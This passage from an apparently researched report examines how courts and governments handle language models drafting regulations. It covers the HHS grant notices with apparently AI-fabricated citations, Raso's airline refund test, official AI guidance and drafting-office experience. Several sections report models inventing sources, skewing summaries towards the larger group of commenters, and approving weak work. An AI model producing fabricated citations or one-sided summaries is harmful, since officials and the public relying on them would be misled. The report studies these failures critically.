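Department heads have never written their own rules. Staff draft them, and Jones and Ünel note that agencies often hire contractors to read and summarise public comments. In 1980 the D.C. Circuit accepted that the Occupational Safety and Health Administration could use outside consultants to help analyse the evidence for a workplace lead standard. Jones and Ünel add that agencies essentially settle many rules before they ask for comments, so practice already fell short of the deliberation that Ascher and Lewis want to protect.

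This tolerance has limits. The D.C. Circuit has warned that reliance on "severely skewed" staff summaries may breach the duty to consider comments, and the same should apply to a model's skewed summaries. Courts will also look behind the published reasons on strong evidence of bad faith. In 2019 the Supreme Court rejected the Commerce Department's plan to add a citizenship question to the census because the department's stated reason, enforcing voting rights, seemed contrived.

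The presumption of regularity may be weaker than it was. Goodman, Watt and Morganstein-Foley (2026), in *The "Presumption of Regularity" in Trump Administration Litigation (5th edition)*, list conduct since January 2025 that courts have seen as departing from it. Jones and Ünel think AI use alone is unlikely to invalidate a rule, but could be decisive for a judge who already distrusts the agency's reasons. The HUD guide that told reviewers to treat deletion as the default and the Transportation Department's meeting notes would be useful evidence in such a case, but opponents would first have to connect one of them to a published rule.

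In *Determining the Reasonableness of Regulating with AI*, Orbea and Froude of Democracy Forward argue that courts should look at AI use more directly. They propose closer scrutiny where Congress left broad value judgments to the agency, where AI did substantive drafting or analysis, and where the rule affects rights or safety. A rule that carries out a detailed instruction from Congress, such as one requiring disclosure of minerals from a war zone, would need less scrutiny.

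These factors are a sensible guide to where an agency should spend its checking time. They are less useful as a legal test because a court would have to know what the model did, which the published rule may not show. Orbea and Froude also assume that models cannot weigh evidence and give reasons. Current models do both, often well, so an argument for human involvement is safer if it rests on who is accountable for the decision.

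An unread draft with sound reasons would therefore probably survive in most US courts. But nobody, including the official who signs it, can know whether the reasons are sound without reading them and checking the evidence.

### Hennepin County v. HHS

One US judge has already had to deal with apparently invented studies in an agency document, in a dispute over grants to prevent teenage pregnancy. Congress has funded local prevention programmes since 2010, including $101 million for 2026. On 23 June 2026 the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) published two notices inviting applications for new grants. Programmes would have to teach abstinence and "body literacy", defined as understanding how a healthy body functions, and could not "normalize" sexual activity among minors.

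Three days later HHS began cancelling existing grants. It cancelled 53 of 67, according to South Seattle Emerald's *Federal Judge Halts Proposed HHS Changes to Teen Pregnancy Prevention Program* (2026). Hennepin County in Minnesota, King County in Washington and two non-profits sued in July. On 19 August, Judge Christopher Cooper granted them a preliminary injunction, which holds while the case continues.

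In the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2026), Judge Cooper gave three main reasons for thinking the new policy arbitrary. First, it was too vague. HHS had not defined terms such as "gender ideology" or "normalize", so grant holders could only guess what would disqualify them. Second, HHS went against the evidence and ignored important parts of the problem. Third, it made large changes, such as cutting the grant period from five years to two, without acknowledging or explaining them. Another judge had struck down an earlier version of the policy in October 2025, mainly for vagueness and lack of explanation.

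The 61-page opinion mentions the suspect studies under the heading of evidence, in one sentence and a supporting reference. Cooper wrote that the notices "(remarkably)" cited studies that appeared not to exist or not to support the claims, "a hallmark of AI-generated citations". The count of two invented articles and three missing ones, out of seven, comes from a declaration the plaintiffs filed, which says the three missing ones have titles similar to those of articles in completely different journals.

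Cooper did not find that HHS had used AI, and did not need to. The headline of HealthDay's *Community Health Grants Spared For Now* (2026), which says the judge found that HHS used fake sources, is therefore a little too strong. The citations also did not decide the case. HHS conceded in its notice that the country had almost no educational standards for body literacy, and it gave no reason for requiring every experimental project to teach the subject. Seven genuine references would not have fixed either problem, or the vagueness.

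The government barely defended the policy, saying that a full discussion was impossible at such short notice. At the hearing, its lawyer suggested that the requirements were less strict than they appeared. Cooper disregarded these qualifications because they "were proposed by counsel, not the agency". By the same principle, HHS could not defend the notices with real studies that its lawyers found during the lawsuit.

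The injunction stops HHS from implementing the new policy, including through the notices, so the plaintiffs can compete for future money. It does not restore the cancelled grants. The government argued that the grants were contracts, and claims on government contracts belong in a different court. Cooper found that question too close to justify a temporary order for payment.

The ruling is preliminary, and Cooper warned that conclusions reached without the full administrative record may change. It also concerns funding notices, which HHS did not put through notice and comment and which are not in the Code of Federal Regulations. Still, Cooper applied the State Farm test because the notices were the agency's final decision on who could qualify. The same test applies to binding rules, so his reasoning about citations should carry over to them.

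*Order on Plaintiffs' Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (Cooper, 2026) required the parties to propose by 1 September a schedule for the rest of the case. *Minn. county alleges federal administration illegally awarded teen pregnancy prevention funds* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reported that Hennepin County's lawyers alleged in October that the government had illegally awarded programme money to a contractor, in unusual haste and out of public view. No final ruling had been publicly reported by early December, and no US court is known to have decided whether using a language model to help draft a binding rule makes the rule unlawful.

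### What a court can do about an unlawful rule

If the challengers win at the end of a case, the court usually cancels the rule, a remedy called vacatur. The previous rule normally comes back into force, and the agency must start again if it still wants the change. The Supreme Court limited nationwide injunctions in 2025 but left open whether the Administrative Procedure Act lets courts cancel a rule for everyone, as they have long done.

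A court can instead leave the rule in force and send it back to the agency for a better explanation, which lawyers call remand without vacatur. Since a 1993 case about fees for nuclear licences, the D.C. Circuit has weighed how serious the defect is, including how likely the agency is to justify the same choice on a second attempt, and how much disruption cancelling the rule would cause. If a fabricated study supported a side point in a safety rule that factories had already spent millions to meet, a judge might well leave the rule in force while the agency corrected its explanation. If the study was the only evidence for the rule's limit, cancellation would be much more likely.

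Some errors have no legal consequence, because the statute tells courts to take account of whether an error was prejudicial, and the challenger usually has to show that it made a difference. An agency with four good studies and one invented one could argue that it would have made the same choice without the invented one. The argument is strong if the four good studies were in the record and the agency relied on them in the preamble. A study that staff found after the rule was published helps much less, because the agency cannot have relied on it when it decided.

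### The nearest duties in other systems

Courts elsewhere ask different questions, and some are more willing than US judges to examine what the official knew or thought. No court in the four other systems compared here is known to have decided a challenge to a binding rule that was brought because a language model drafted it.

| System | What a court examines | What it can do with an unlawful rule |
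|---|---|---|
| United States | The agency's published reasons, tested against its record | Cancel it, or send it back and leave it in force |
| United Kingdom | Whether the minister took reasonable steps to get the relevant information | Quash it, since 2022 sometimes with a delay or only for the future |
| Canada | Whether the rule is reasonable in light of the law and the facts | Declare it invalid |
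| Australia | Whether an official made a decision, and made it within the power given | Declare it invalid |
| European Union | Whether the institution stated its reasons and took account of the relevant facts | Annul it, sometimes keeping its effects for a time |

#### United Kingdom

In 1976 the education secretary ordered Tameside council to go ahead with abolishing selection in its schools. The House of Lords ruled against the minister. Lord Diplock said that a court must consider whether the minister asked the right question and took reasonable steps to find the information needed to answer it. This duty of inquiry applies to regulations as well as individual decisions.

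The duty of inquiry is modest. Ministers decide how much inquiry is enough, and a court steps in only if no reasonable minister could have been satisfied with it. Nobody has tested whether a department meets this standard when it copies references from a model without looking them up. That practice would have been easier to defend in 2022 than it is now, because fabricated citations are now a well-known problem and checking that a source exists takes minutes. English courts can also set aside a decision for a clear mistake of fact that played a material part in the reasoning, though they developed that ground in asylum cases and may not extend it to general rules.

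Ministers sign far more documents than they can study. Under Carltona v Commissioners of Works (1943), officials may take decisions in the minister's name, and the law treats these as the minister's own. The judges justified this on the ground that the minister answers to Parliament for what officials do. A language model holds no office, so Carltona does not obviously cover a decision that a model makes. An official acting for the minister can still adopt a model's draft.

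The Court of Appeal held in 2005 that a minister who decides personally is not treated as knowing everything the officials know. The case concerned a statutory instrument that banned the herbal remedy kava-kava. The ban survived because the law did not require the minister to consider the expert opinion missing from the briefing. If a model's summary left out something the law did require the minister to consider, the instrument would be at risk even if staff had read the original.

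#### Canada

Canadian courts ask whether a decision is reasonable. In the leading case, Canada v Vavilov (2019), the Supreme Court said that reasons must hold together logically and fit the law and facts. It also said that a decision may be unreasonable if the official fundamentally misunderstood the evidence, but that minor slips are not enough. In Auer v Auer (2024), the court confirmed that the reasonableness standard applies to regulations.

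Governments often publish no formal reasons for a regulation, so judges may infer its reasons from other documents, such as the impact analysis. An invented study in that analysis could undermine the regulation. The challenger must still overcome a presumption that the regulation is valid, and courts do not review whether the policy is wise.

Judges have already heard complaints about software in individual cases. In 2023 a work permit applicant objected that immigration officials had used Chinook, a tool that gathers application data for officers. The Federal Court said that an officer had made the decision, and it reviewed whether that decision was reasonable. Chinook is much simpler than a language model, but the court's approach is close to what Jones and Ünel expect of US courts.

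#### Australia

In Australia, the issue has been whether anyone made a decision at all. In Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation (2018), a tax official entered details into a template system, which produced a letter. The taxpayer read it as an offer to cancel the interest on his debt if he paid a lump sum, and he paid. The tax office then said that it had not decided to cancel the interest. Two of the three judges agreed, because a decision requires both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward sign of it, and the official had not seen the letter before it went out. Justice Kerr dissented, arguing that the law had to recognise that technology had changed how decisions are made.

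The majority's view in Pintarich would rarely affect a rule, because somebody normally approves the text and intends it to become law. It could matter if a model added a clause that nobody noticed, because the signing official would have approved the document without reaching any conclusion about that clause. The case concerned an individual's tax, and it is uncertain whether a court would apply it to part of a regulation.

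Australian judges are also more willing than American ones to consider how long an official spent on a decision. In 2017 the Full Federal Court set aside two visa decisions because the immigration minister had spent at most 43 minutes on both together, too little for genuine consideration. The High Court eased the burden on ministers in 2024 by holding that they may rely on a department's summary of a person's arguments if it is accurate and full enough. If a model wrote the summary, the lawfulness of the decision could depend on whether someone had checked the summary against the originals. Both cases concerned individuals, whom the law protects more closely than it protects the public affected by a general rule.

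#### European Union

Article 296 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union requires EU institutions to state the reasons for their legal acts. For a general regulation, they may simply describe the situation that led to the regulation and its aims, usually in the numbered recitals at the start. A model can write fluent recitals in seconds, so this duty alone provides little protection.

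EU judges also check the facts behind an act. In 2006 the Court of Justice annulled new rules on cotton subsidies after a challenge by Spain, but kept them in force until the Council of the EU could replace them. The Council had relied on a comparison of crop profits that left out some labour costs, and it had not examined the effect on the mills that process the cotton. The court said that institutions must be able to show the basic facts they took into account. An institution that based a regulation on a nonexistent study would have trouble meeting that standard, however good the recitals were.

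## What governments tell their own staff

Courts judge a rule after publication, but governments can tell their staff how to use a language model before they draft with one, and several now do. Their instructions range from a binding White House memorandum for agencies to optional web guidance. Nearly all of them cover AI in general and include little about writing law.

### The texts side by side

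The main US text is *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), known as M-25-21, from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that includes OIRA. It went to the heads of all departments and agencies on 3 April 2025 and replaced a Biden-era memorandum. It tells agencies to adopt AI faster and to manage the risks of "high-impact" uses. OMB's online list of memoranda showed no replacement in July 2026, and the government's personnel agency was still applying M-25-21 in late August. OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), issued in December, sets conditions for the language models that agencies buy.

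The UK government published its AI Playbook in February 2025. Canada's Treasury Board Secretariat first issued its guide on generative AI in September 2023 and has revised it since. The second version of Australia's policy for agencies took effect on 15 December 2025. Australia also has separate guidance for staff who use public tools such as ChatGPT. New Zealand's Government Chief Digital Officer issued guidance on generative AI in February 2025. In 2023, the European Commission gave its staff guidelines on generative AI tools available online.

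The clearest step reported in South Africa since two ministries were embarrassed in April 2026 covers only one department. Home Affairs promised to add AI checks and declarations to its internal approvals.

| Text | May staff draft law or policy with a model? | Who checks the output, and how | Disclosure or record | Who is accountable | Binding on staff? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US memorandum M-25-21 | Not addressed; agencies "should" write their own generative AI policy | For high-impact uses, human oversight "suitable" to them | Yearly public inventory of AI uses | The official who accepts the risk of the use | Binds agencies; the public cannot enforce it |
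| UK AI Playbook | Yes, with no special rule for legislation | People, through "meaningful human control" | Public records of some tools | The department and the owner of each project | No, guidance |
| Canada's guide | Yes, with no special rule for legislation | The user, against "trusted sources" | Users should say when they used AI for content | The user, who should "take responsibility" for it | No, guidance |
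| Australia's policy and staff guidance | Yes, with no special rule for legislation | The user, who should "critically assess" it | Agency transparency statement and internal register | The user, and named officials in each agency | Policy binds most agencies; staff guidance is advice |
| New Zealand's guidance | Yes, with no special rule for legislation | The user, for accuracy and bias | Encourages openness about use | The agency | No, guidance |
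| European Commission guidelines | Staff may not copy output directly into binding texts | The user, who should "critically assess" it | None in the guidelines | The staff member | Internal instruction |
| South Africa, Home Affairs | Not specified | Checks during internal approval | Staff declarations | Not specified | Promised in April 2026 |

Officials in some countries have more duties than the "binding" column shows, because older codes of conduct also apply. The UK Civil Service Code requires officials to base their advice to ministers on the evidence and to present the facts accurately. Australia's Public Service Act requires employees to act with care and diligence. An official who passes on an invented study could breach either without breaking any rule about AI.

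In M-25-21, OMB wants officials "at the lowest appropriate level" to assess and accept the risks of an AI use, so that approval is quick. But a rule usually goes out under the name of a department head or another senior appointee. The person who accepted the drafting tool's risks may therefore be several grades below the person who answers for the text, and OMB does not require the two to consult each other.

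### Which of them mention binding rules

Of these documents, only the Commission's guidelines name legally binding texts as a particular concern. They tell staff to "never directly replicate the output of a generative AI model in public documents". This rule is clear, but it has two large gaps. An official who rewrites a model's paragraph has not directly replicated it, even if a false claim survives the rewriting. The guidelines cover tools available online, so the ban does not obviously apply to GPT@EC, an in-house tool the Commission has since given its staff.

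The Commission wrote those guidelines when the main worry was what staff might type into a public chatbot. The UK Cabinet Office had the same worry in 2023, when it gave drafting a paper on a change of policy as an example of inappropriate use, because the official would have to reveal the unpublished policy to a public tool. That reason was sound at the time, but secure government versions of the same models have largely removed it. The models' output can still be wrong, and the early rules treated that risk mostly as a matter of common sense.

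OMB's M-25-21 applies when an agency uses AI to help write a rule, such as using Gemini to help write one about truck brakes, just as it applies to any other use of AI. The memorandum excludes "regulatory actions designed to prescribe law or policy regarding non-agency uses of AI", and the December 2025 memorandum has the same exclusion. The exclusion covers agencies that regulate other people's AI, for example by setting safety standards for self-driving cars.

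### Whether drafting a rule is a "high-impact" use

M-25-21 imposes its safeguards only on high-impact AI. OMB counts a use as high-impact when the AI's output is "a principal basis" for a decision or action that has a legal, material, binding or significant effect on certain interests. These include civil rights, access to housing, employment and government services, health and safety, and critical infrastructure. Many federal rules plainly affect one of these interests, but it is harder to decide when a model's draft is a principal basis for the rule.

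OMB presumes that 15 categories of use are high-impact, including medical diagnosis, crime forecasting and decisions on benefits. The list includes translation when the responses are legally binding, but it does not include rulemaking. A model that translates a binding letter to a tenant is therefore presumed to be high-impact, while one that drafts the housing regulation that the letter is based on is not.

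The list is not exhaustive, so an agency can still decide that drafting a rule meets the definition. But because rule drafting is not listed, an official who decides it does not meet the definition does not have to explain why in writing to the agency's Chief AI Officer, as they would have to for a listed use.

The best guide to the phrase "principal basis" is *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process* (2026), which the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's personnel agency, sent to departments on 27 August 2026. Among other things, it covers models that draft job announcements. In OPM's view, such a draft is usually not a principal basis for anything, provided that the responsible official independently reviews, revises and adopts it, because the official's own work then justifies the final text. If the official adopts the draft "without substantive,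 documented review", the justification rests on the draft and the agency should treat the use as high-impact.

OPM calls this test "functional, not formal", so a signature at the end does not determine the result. This is consistent with OMB's statement that a use can be high-impact with or without human oversight.

The same reasoning applies fairly easily to rules. An agency would not be making a high-impact use of AI if its lawyers decided what a rule should do, used a model for the first draft and then checked that draft against the statute and the evidence. HUD's use of its SweetREX tool seems to be high-impact, because reviewers were to treat the tool's proposed repeals as the default. The Transportation Department's plan would probably be high-impact too if, as one employee feared, it left rule writers with nothing to do but proofread. Skerry (2026) cites that employee in *Don't Believe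 the Hype*, a memo for the advocacy group Public Citizen.

This reading has no official backing. OPM wrote only about hiring. It described its assessments as its own views, developed in consultation with OMB, and not as OMB determinations. OMB is not known to have published a view on rule drafting.

The test is also awkwardly circular, because it exempts an agency from the safeguards if its staff have already reviewed the draft carefully. Other agencies must apply the safeguards, but to do so they would first have to admit that nobody had reviewed the draft properly.

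### What the high-impact label would add

Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to put minimum practices in place for high-impact uses, and they must stop any use that does not comply. They must test the system before deploying it and write an impact assessment, and someone in the agency who did not help develop the system must review that assessment. They must also monitor results, train the system's operators and provide human oversight. People affected by decisions must have access to human review and a chance to appeal where appropriate, and the public must be able to give feedback.

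The requirements have two exceptions. A Chief AI Officer can waive a requirement in writing if meeting it would increase risk overall or create an "unacceptable impediment" to critical operations. Small, short pilots are exempt if the Chief AI Officer certifies them, but the agency must still apply the practices where practicable.

These practices suit a system that makes the same kind of decision about thousands of people. An applicant who is refused a benefit can appeal, but a regulation has no applicant, and the public can already respond to a proposed rule through notice and comment. Testing has limited use for one-off policy choices, as Coglianese argued about air quality limits. None of the practices requires anyone to read a study that the draft cites. The independent reviewer examines the impact assessment, not the rule.

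The label would still be useful because the tests, the assessment and the signature of the official who accepted the risk would be on file before anyone sued. A Chief AI Officer would also know that a model was drafting the rule.

In M-25-21, OMB also briefly reminds agencies to follow its existing standards for the information they publish. These standards bear more directly on fabricated evidence. They come from the Information Quality Act of 2000, which requires agencies to ensure that the information they publish is accurate and objective, and to let people ask for corrections. They apply to published evidence whether a person or a language model drafted it.

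### What the human has to do

Almost every government requires human oversight, but few describe what it involves. M-25-21 calls for oversight "suitable for high-impact use cases". The UK Playbook calls for meaningful human control and says people should validate high-risk decisions that AI has influenced. US agencies' own policies are stricter about when a person must check but no clearer about how. The Department of the Interior (2026) says output accuracy "must be validated with human oversight". The National Archives (2025) requires its staff to review and validate everything an approved AI assistant produces.

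An official could read a draft without opening any sources, find it plausible, and believe in good faith that this counted as oversight or validation.

Canada's more practical guide tells users not to treat generated content as authoritative and to check it against trusted sources. It also advises them to form their own view before asking a model for ideas or recommendations. This is a sensible precaution against automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny. An official who has already decided what a rule should do is more likely to notice when the draft does something else.

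The fullest account of a proper check is in OPM's table on screening job applicants. A model may search an applicant's file and summarise it, on several conditions:

- The summary must point to the specific documents behind each finding, and the deciding official must be able to open them.
- The official must review the underlying record, and must be confident of reaching the same result from the source documents themselves.
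- The written reasons must rest on that record. If they merely restate the model's reasons without checking them against the file, OPM treats the model's output as the basis for the decision.
- The agency must test accuracy by sampling, with particular attention to findings that would remove someone from consideration.

With small changes, this would make a good instruction for drafting a preamble. Every factual claim would cite a document in the record, someone would open that document, and the agency would draw its reasons from the evidence, not from the model's account of it. Claims that support taking away a protection would get extra attention, as rejections do in hiring. Sampling transfers badly. It can show that a tool screens thousands of applications well enough, but a regulation has a limited number of claims and provisions, and a single wrong one can bind everybody.

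The strictest description of review comes from an OPM memo written to encourage AI use. OPM's chief information officer, Adam Starr, said the memo was meant to help "overly cautious" agencies that treated any AI in hiring as high-impact, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026).

Even OPM's conditions deal mainly with what a model included. Skerry points out that officials would also have to find what it left out, such as an important study. He argues that all this checking would probably take longer than having experts build the record themselves. That is plausible for a new scientific question, because the only way to find a missing study is to do the search again. It is less convincing when staff already know the evidence and want help organising it. Skerry gives no measurements, and the proponents who promise large savings give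 none that include the time spent checking.

Skerry argues that agencies should not use AI in rulemaking at all. If agencies do use it, Public Citizen wants them to disclose which system they used and how, label documents that AI wrote in whole or in part, and never rubber-stamp a decision. This is more specific than anything in M-25-21, which requires a public inventory of AI uses but not labels on individual rules.

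### What staff must keep

Checking a draft later is easier if someone has kept the prompts. Federal law requires US agencies to preserve records that document their decisions, and in August 2026 the National Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials* explained how this applies to AI. Under the guidance, using a chatbot does not by itself create a federal record. That depends on whether staff later relied on the material for a decision, circulated it or saved it in an agency system for official business.

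A prompt that an employee saves and shares with colleagues who are working on a rule is therefore likely to be a record. Preliminary research that the employee never uses is not a record, and a rough draft that never circulates usually is not one either. Text that stays on the servers of ChatGPT or Claude is not necessarily a record until someone downloads it or otherwise captures it in an agency system and uses it officially.

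Many prompts that count as federal records may not be kept for long. The National Archives lets agencies destroy an "intermediary" record, one used to create a later record, as soon as the later one exists. An official who treated the prompts for a preamble as intermediary could delete them once the preamble was finished. The guidance covers only the Federal Records Act, so other duties, such as preserving evidence for a lawsuit, could still require the agency to keep them. But an agency that wants to show how it checked a model's work cannot rely on the guidance's minimum requirements.

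### Evidence that anyone complies

No government is known to have published an audit of whether officials check the text that models draft for them. The available evidence concerns related duties and is not encouraging.

In the United States, the gap in safeguards comes mostly from how agencies classify their tools. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, told FedScoop that agencies have often concluded in their inventories that a tool is not high-impact if it does not directly make the decision. Anex-Ries worries that such a tool can still significantly affect the outcome without being subject to the safeguards. An agency that reasons this way would never label rule drafting high-impact, because a human always signs the rule. The inventories also cover only the tools that agencies list, and HUD did not list SweetREX.

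The Government Accountability Office, which audits for Congress, reported in July 2025 that the generative AI uses listed by a group of agencies rose from 32 to 282 in a year. M-25-21 said that agencies "should" have a policy on acceptable use by late December 2025, but used "must" for compliance plans and inventories.

In an audit of the Australian tax office's governance of AI, published in February 2025, the Australian National Audit Office found that about three quarters of the models in use lacked a completed data ethics assessment, which the tax office's own rules required. These were mostly models for analysing data, not chatbots, but the finding is still relevant because it concerns a large, well-resourced agency that often did not follow its own written rules.

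The Commission's guidelines have faced one public challenge. In 2025 the Irish Council for Civil Liberties complained to the European Ombudsman after finding links with a ChatGPT marker in the Commission's reply to a request for documents. As in the American children's health report, the marker suggests that someone used ChatGPT to search for sources, not that they copied its prose, which the guidelines forbid.

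Compliance is hard to measure at all where, as in South Africa's communications department, the only check is what staff choose to disclose.

### The Administrative Conference's advice

The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS) is a small federal agency that studies how other agencies work and recommends improvements. Its recommendations are not binding, but agencies and courts take them seriously. ACUS's statement *Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2020), adopted two years before ChatGPT was released, weighed lower costs and more consistent decisions against the danger that AI would displace human judgement and discretion. It identified issues for agencies to consider and mildly suggested that they "might prioritize transparency".

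In 2023, as Skerry recounts, ACUS recommended that agencies use algorithmic tools to find existing rules that are outdated, redundant or overlapping, or that contain typographical errors and wrong cross-references. It also asked the General Services Administration to explore tools for the whole government and OMB to give guidance on them. A person can quickly confirm the tool's answer for most of these tasks. If software reports that a rule refers to a section that no longer exists, a lawyer can look it up in a minute. DOGE's tool extended the same idea to questions that take real legal work.

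On 11 June 2026, ACUS members adopted advice on drafting preambles to new rules (*Adoption of Recommendations*, 2026). The advice is meant to help agencies explain how they determined their legal authority, evaluated the record and reached their policy decisions. The official summary does not mention AI, but the advice is still useful to anyone drafting with a model, because officials have to be able to give these three explanations without the model's help.

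Another ACUS project, described on Notice & Comment, examines how agencies process public comments, including their use of AI and other algorithmic tools. According to Skerry, ACUS has declared that it does not use or intend to use any AI covered by M-25-21.

### Bills in Congress

Congress has required agencies since 2022 to keep an inventory of their AI uses, but it has not legislated on how they may use AI to write rules. Skerry discusses one bill on the subject, H.R. 67, the Modernizing Retrospective Regulatory Review Act. It would have OIRA issue guidance on using algorithmic tools and AI to review existing regulations, much as ACUS recommended in 2023. According to Skerry, the bill would also let agency heads order a review of any regulation they choose and add AI to the tools that agencies can use to assess mass comments.

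Public Citizen and the Coalition for Sensible Safeguards, an alliance that defends regulation, oppose the bill, mainly because its reviews would look for burdens on industry and not for rules that are too weak to protect the public. That objection concerns the purpose of the reviews and would apply equally if people did all the reading. As Skerry describes it, the bill would also widen the use of AI without setting any standard for checking the results, which matters more for verification.

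H.R. 67 was still pending in May 2026. It will lapse unless both chambers pass it and the president signs it before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. If it lapses, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

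## Drafting and checking the legal text

Governments' instructions to staff seldom distinguish between using a model to write a press summary of a rule and using one to write its penalty clause. Rule writers can make that distinction themselves by asking how much harm an error would do and how easily a person could detect it.

Ascher's *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* argues that agencies should match the amount of review to how serious a mistake would be, and should not use a model where checking its work takes as much effort as doing the work. A lawyer can readily check a model's claim that a rule fits one court decision, but checking a claim that it fits every relevant decision would mean redoing the research.

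| Task | Harm from an error | How easily a person can detect it | Sensible use of a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain-language summary | Usually low; the law is unchanged | Easily, by reading it beside the rule | Write the draft |
| Table of changes | Low to moderate | Easily; software can compare the old and new texts | Explain changes that software has found |
| Preamble section | High; courts judge the rule on it | Moderately for what it includes, poorly for what it omits | Write a draft from reasons that officials have settled |
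| Definition | High; it alters every clause that uses the term | Poorly, because the effects appear elsewhere | List the uses of the term and suggest awkward cases |
| Penalty clause | Very high | Fairly easily; the clause is short and the statute sets limits | Look for faults in a lawyer's draft |
| Choice of policy | Very high | Hardly at all; there is no correct text to compare | Argue against the officials' choice |

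The placings can shift with the consequences of an error. A wrong summary of a benefits rule could lead people to miss a claim deadline, so it needs more care than a summary of a rule on agency letterheads. But a person should nearly always write the first draft of definitions and penalty clauses. These are only a few lines long, so a model saves very little typing, and most of the work is deciding what they should do.

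A policy choice can also look like a reading task. Coglianese describes how DOGE staff asked a model which Department of Veterans Affairs contracts were not "directly supporting patient care". The text of a contract could not show what a hospital would lose without it, and the model picked out contracts for critical safety equipment, among others. The developer later said that nobody should run the code and follow its output.

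### The airline refund test

The most complete public test of a model on a federal rule is almost two years old. In *AI-Generated Regulation*, published by the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, Raso (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet the Transportation Department's 2021 proposal on refunds for late baggage and all the substantive comments, asked for a final rule, and compared the result with the one the department had issued. Of about 29 comments, 14 came from airlines and four from consumer groups.

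Claude's draft had the right format but read more like a summary of a final rule. It dismissed some comments without giving reasons and ignored others. It also made several changes to the proposal, all of which favoured the airlines.

Raso then repeated the exercise with only four comments, two from airline associations and two from travellers' groups. This time the draft came closer to the department's rule.

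| Issue | Proposal | Actual final rule | Claude, all comments | Claude, four comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refund due on domestic flights after | 12 hours | 12 hours | 18 hours | 12 hours |
| Refund due on international flights after | 25 hours | 15 or 30 hours, depending on flight length | 30 hours | 15 hours |
| Clock starts when | Passenger can leave the plane | Passenger can leave the plane | Passenger reports the bag missing | Passenger can leave the plane |
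| Clock can stop while the bag waits at the airport | Yes | No | Yes | No |

Raso concluded that the number of commenters on each side had influenced Claude more than the strength of their arguments. This is plausible, but the conclusion is based on two drafts. The second run changed the length of the input as well as the balance of opinion, and a model can give different answers to the same prompt. Several runs with each set of comments would have provided better evidence.

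Raso used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, through a service that accepted only five files at a time, and expected later models to do better. Later models can read far more material and write at much greater length, so the thin explanations are probably the fault that has improved most. Nobody has publicly repeated the test with a 2026 model, so it is unclear whether the bias towards the larger group remains.

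### Narrower tests since 2025

*The Potential Role of AI in Legislative Research and Drafting* (George Mason University, June 2025) announced a pilot in which Richard Beutel and Art Nicewick had ChatGPT and Grok analyse a Senate bill on defence purchasing and suggest improvements. The university later reported that an expert panel, which included members of the Senate Armed Services Committee, found the summaries and historical comparisons helpful. The panel thought the models were weaker on political interests and did not always indicate when they lacked information. It also worried that staff would come to prefer small adjustments to larger reforms, because models are good at refining existing text.

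Using a language model to refine a legal text risks changing its meaning. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) tested whether a machine could rewrite a rule without doing so. It used five rules written to govern AI models, and seven people judged whether each revision had substantially shifted the original. Revisions from a model that had only received a prompt failed both of the study's checks, while those from models the researchers had trained for the task passed both for most of the rules. The sample was small and included no government regulations, but asking a model to "tidy up" a clause also relies on a prompt alone.

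In *Are LLM Assistants Regulatory Ready?*, Virgolin, Haszprunar and Regenold (2026) asked three off-the-shelf assistants and five purpose-built ones 110 questions about the EU's AI Act. They scored the answers and their references, in some cases after a simulated user had pushed back. The purpose-built assistants were not reliably better, so a ministry that buys a legal drafting tool still has to test it.

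### What drafting offices report

The most pessimistic account concerns the House Office of Legislative Counsel, whose lawyers turn the proposals of US representatives into bills. One anonymous person who has advised the office claims it now spends longer fixing AI-drafted bills than it would need to write them from scratch, according to The Next Web's *AI-drafted bills are swamping the House office that writes US laws*, which summarises a Politico report of August 2026. According to the office's own figures, requests rose only 5.7% over the first 13 months of this Congress, compared with the same period of the last one, but each request could take more work. Warren Burke, who heads the office, told Congress in March that text from outside often takes significantly longer to revise, whether a person or a computer wrote it.

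Burke's predecessor, Wade Ballou, said that AI would miss whether a sum of money should be a tax credit, a deduction, an exclusion or a grant. A bill has to use one of the four, so a model drafting one will pick for itself, and a staff member who does not know the difference will not notice that this is a policy choice.

Expert drafters used to settle policy questions before writing legal text. TaxProf Blog's *AI Slop Floods Legislative Counsel After Decades of Declining Congressional Capacity* (2026) describes how Ward Hussey, the main drafter of US tax law for much of the post-war period, grilled committee staff about their choices and the alternatives before he wrote anything. The tax committee dropped its purely conceptual stage in the mid-1990s and began to demand legislative text at the start. The practice of drafting text before settling policy therefore long predates chatbots, which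 have made it much easier.

British drafters still work much as Hussey did. *Legislative drafting* (2026), a fictional example on the government's website, pairs a drafter's first clause with a covering note full of questions for the department, and explains that drafting often raises policy questions nobody had considered. Jessica de Mounteney, who leads the UK's Office of the Parliamentary Counsel, told Brecknell (2026) that great difficulty in drafting a provision is a sign of an incoherent policy. Drafters who use a model lose that warning, because the model will write a fluent clause even when the policy is confused.

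De Mounteney also said that models could not yet do the analysis needed to interrogate policy proposals, and that counterparts across the Commonwealth had found the same. Four months later, the minister Thomas-Symonds (2026) said in *Cabinet Office* that UK departments most commonly use AI to check, critique and question drafts, while a lead human drafter remains responsible for the text. Both statements can be true because a model can find an ambiguous sentence without knowing what a minister wants. Thomas-Symonds also said that an online AI Knowledge Hub had replaced the UK AI Playbook.

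A model's approval is weaker evidence than its criticisms. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025), GPT-4o marked answers that models had written for the qualifying exam of Poland's National Board of Appeal, which hears disputes over public contracts. Although its prompt contained the marking criteria and the correct legal analysis, GPT-4o gave very high marks for the use of legal provisions and for logic, where the human examiners had listed many weaknesses. Newer models may mark better, but an office would have to test that before relying on a report that finds no problems.

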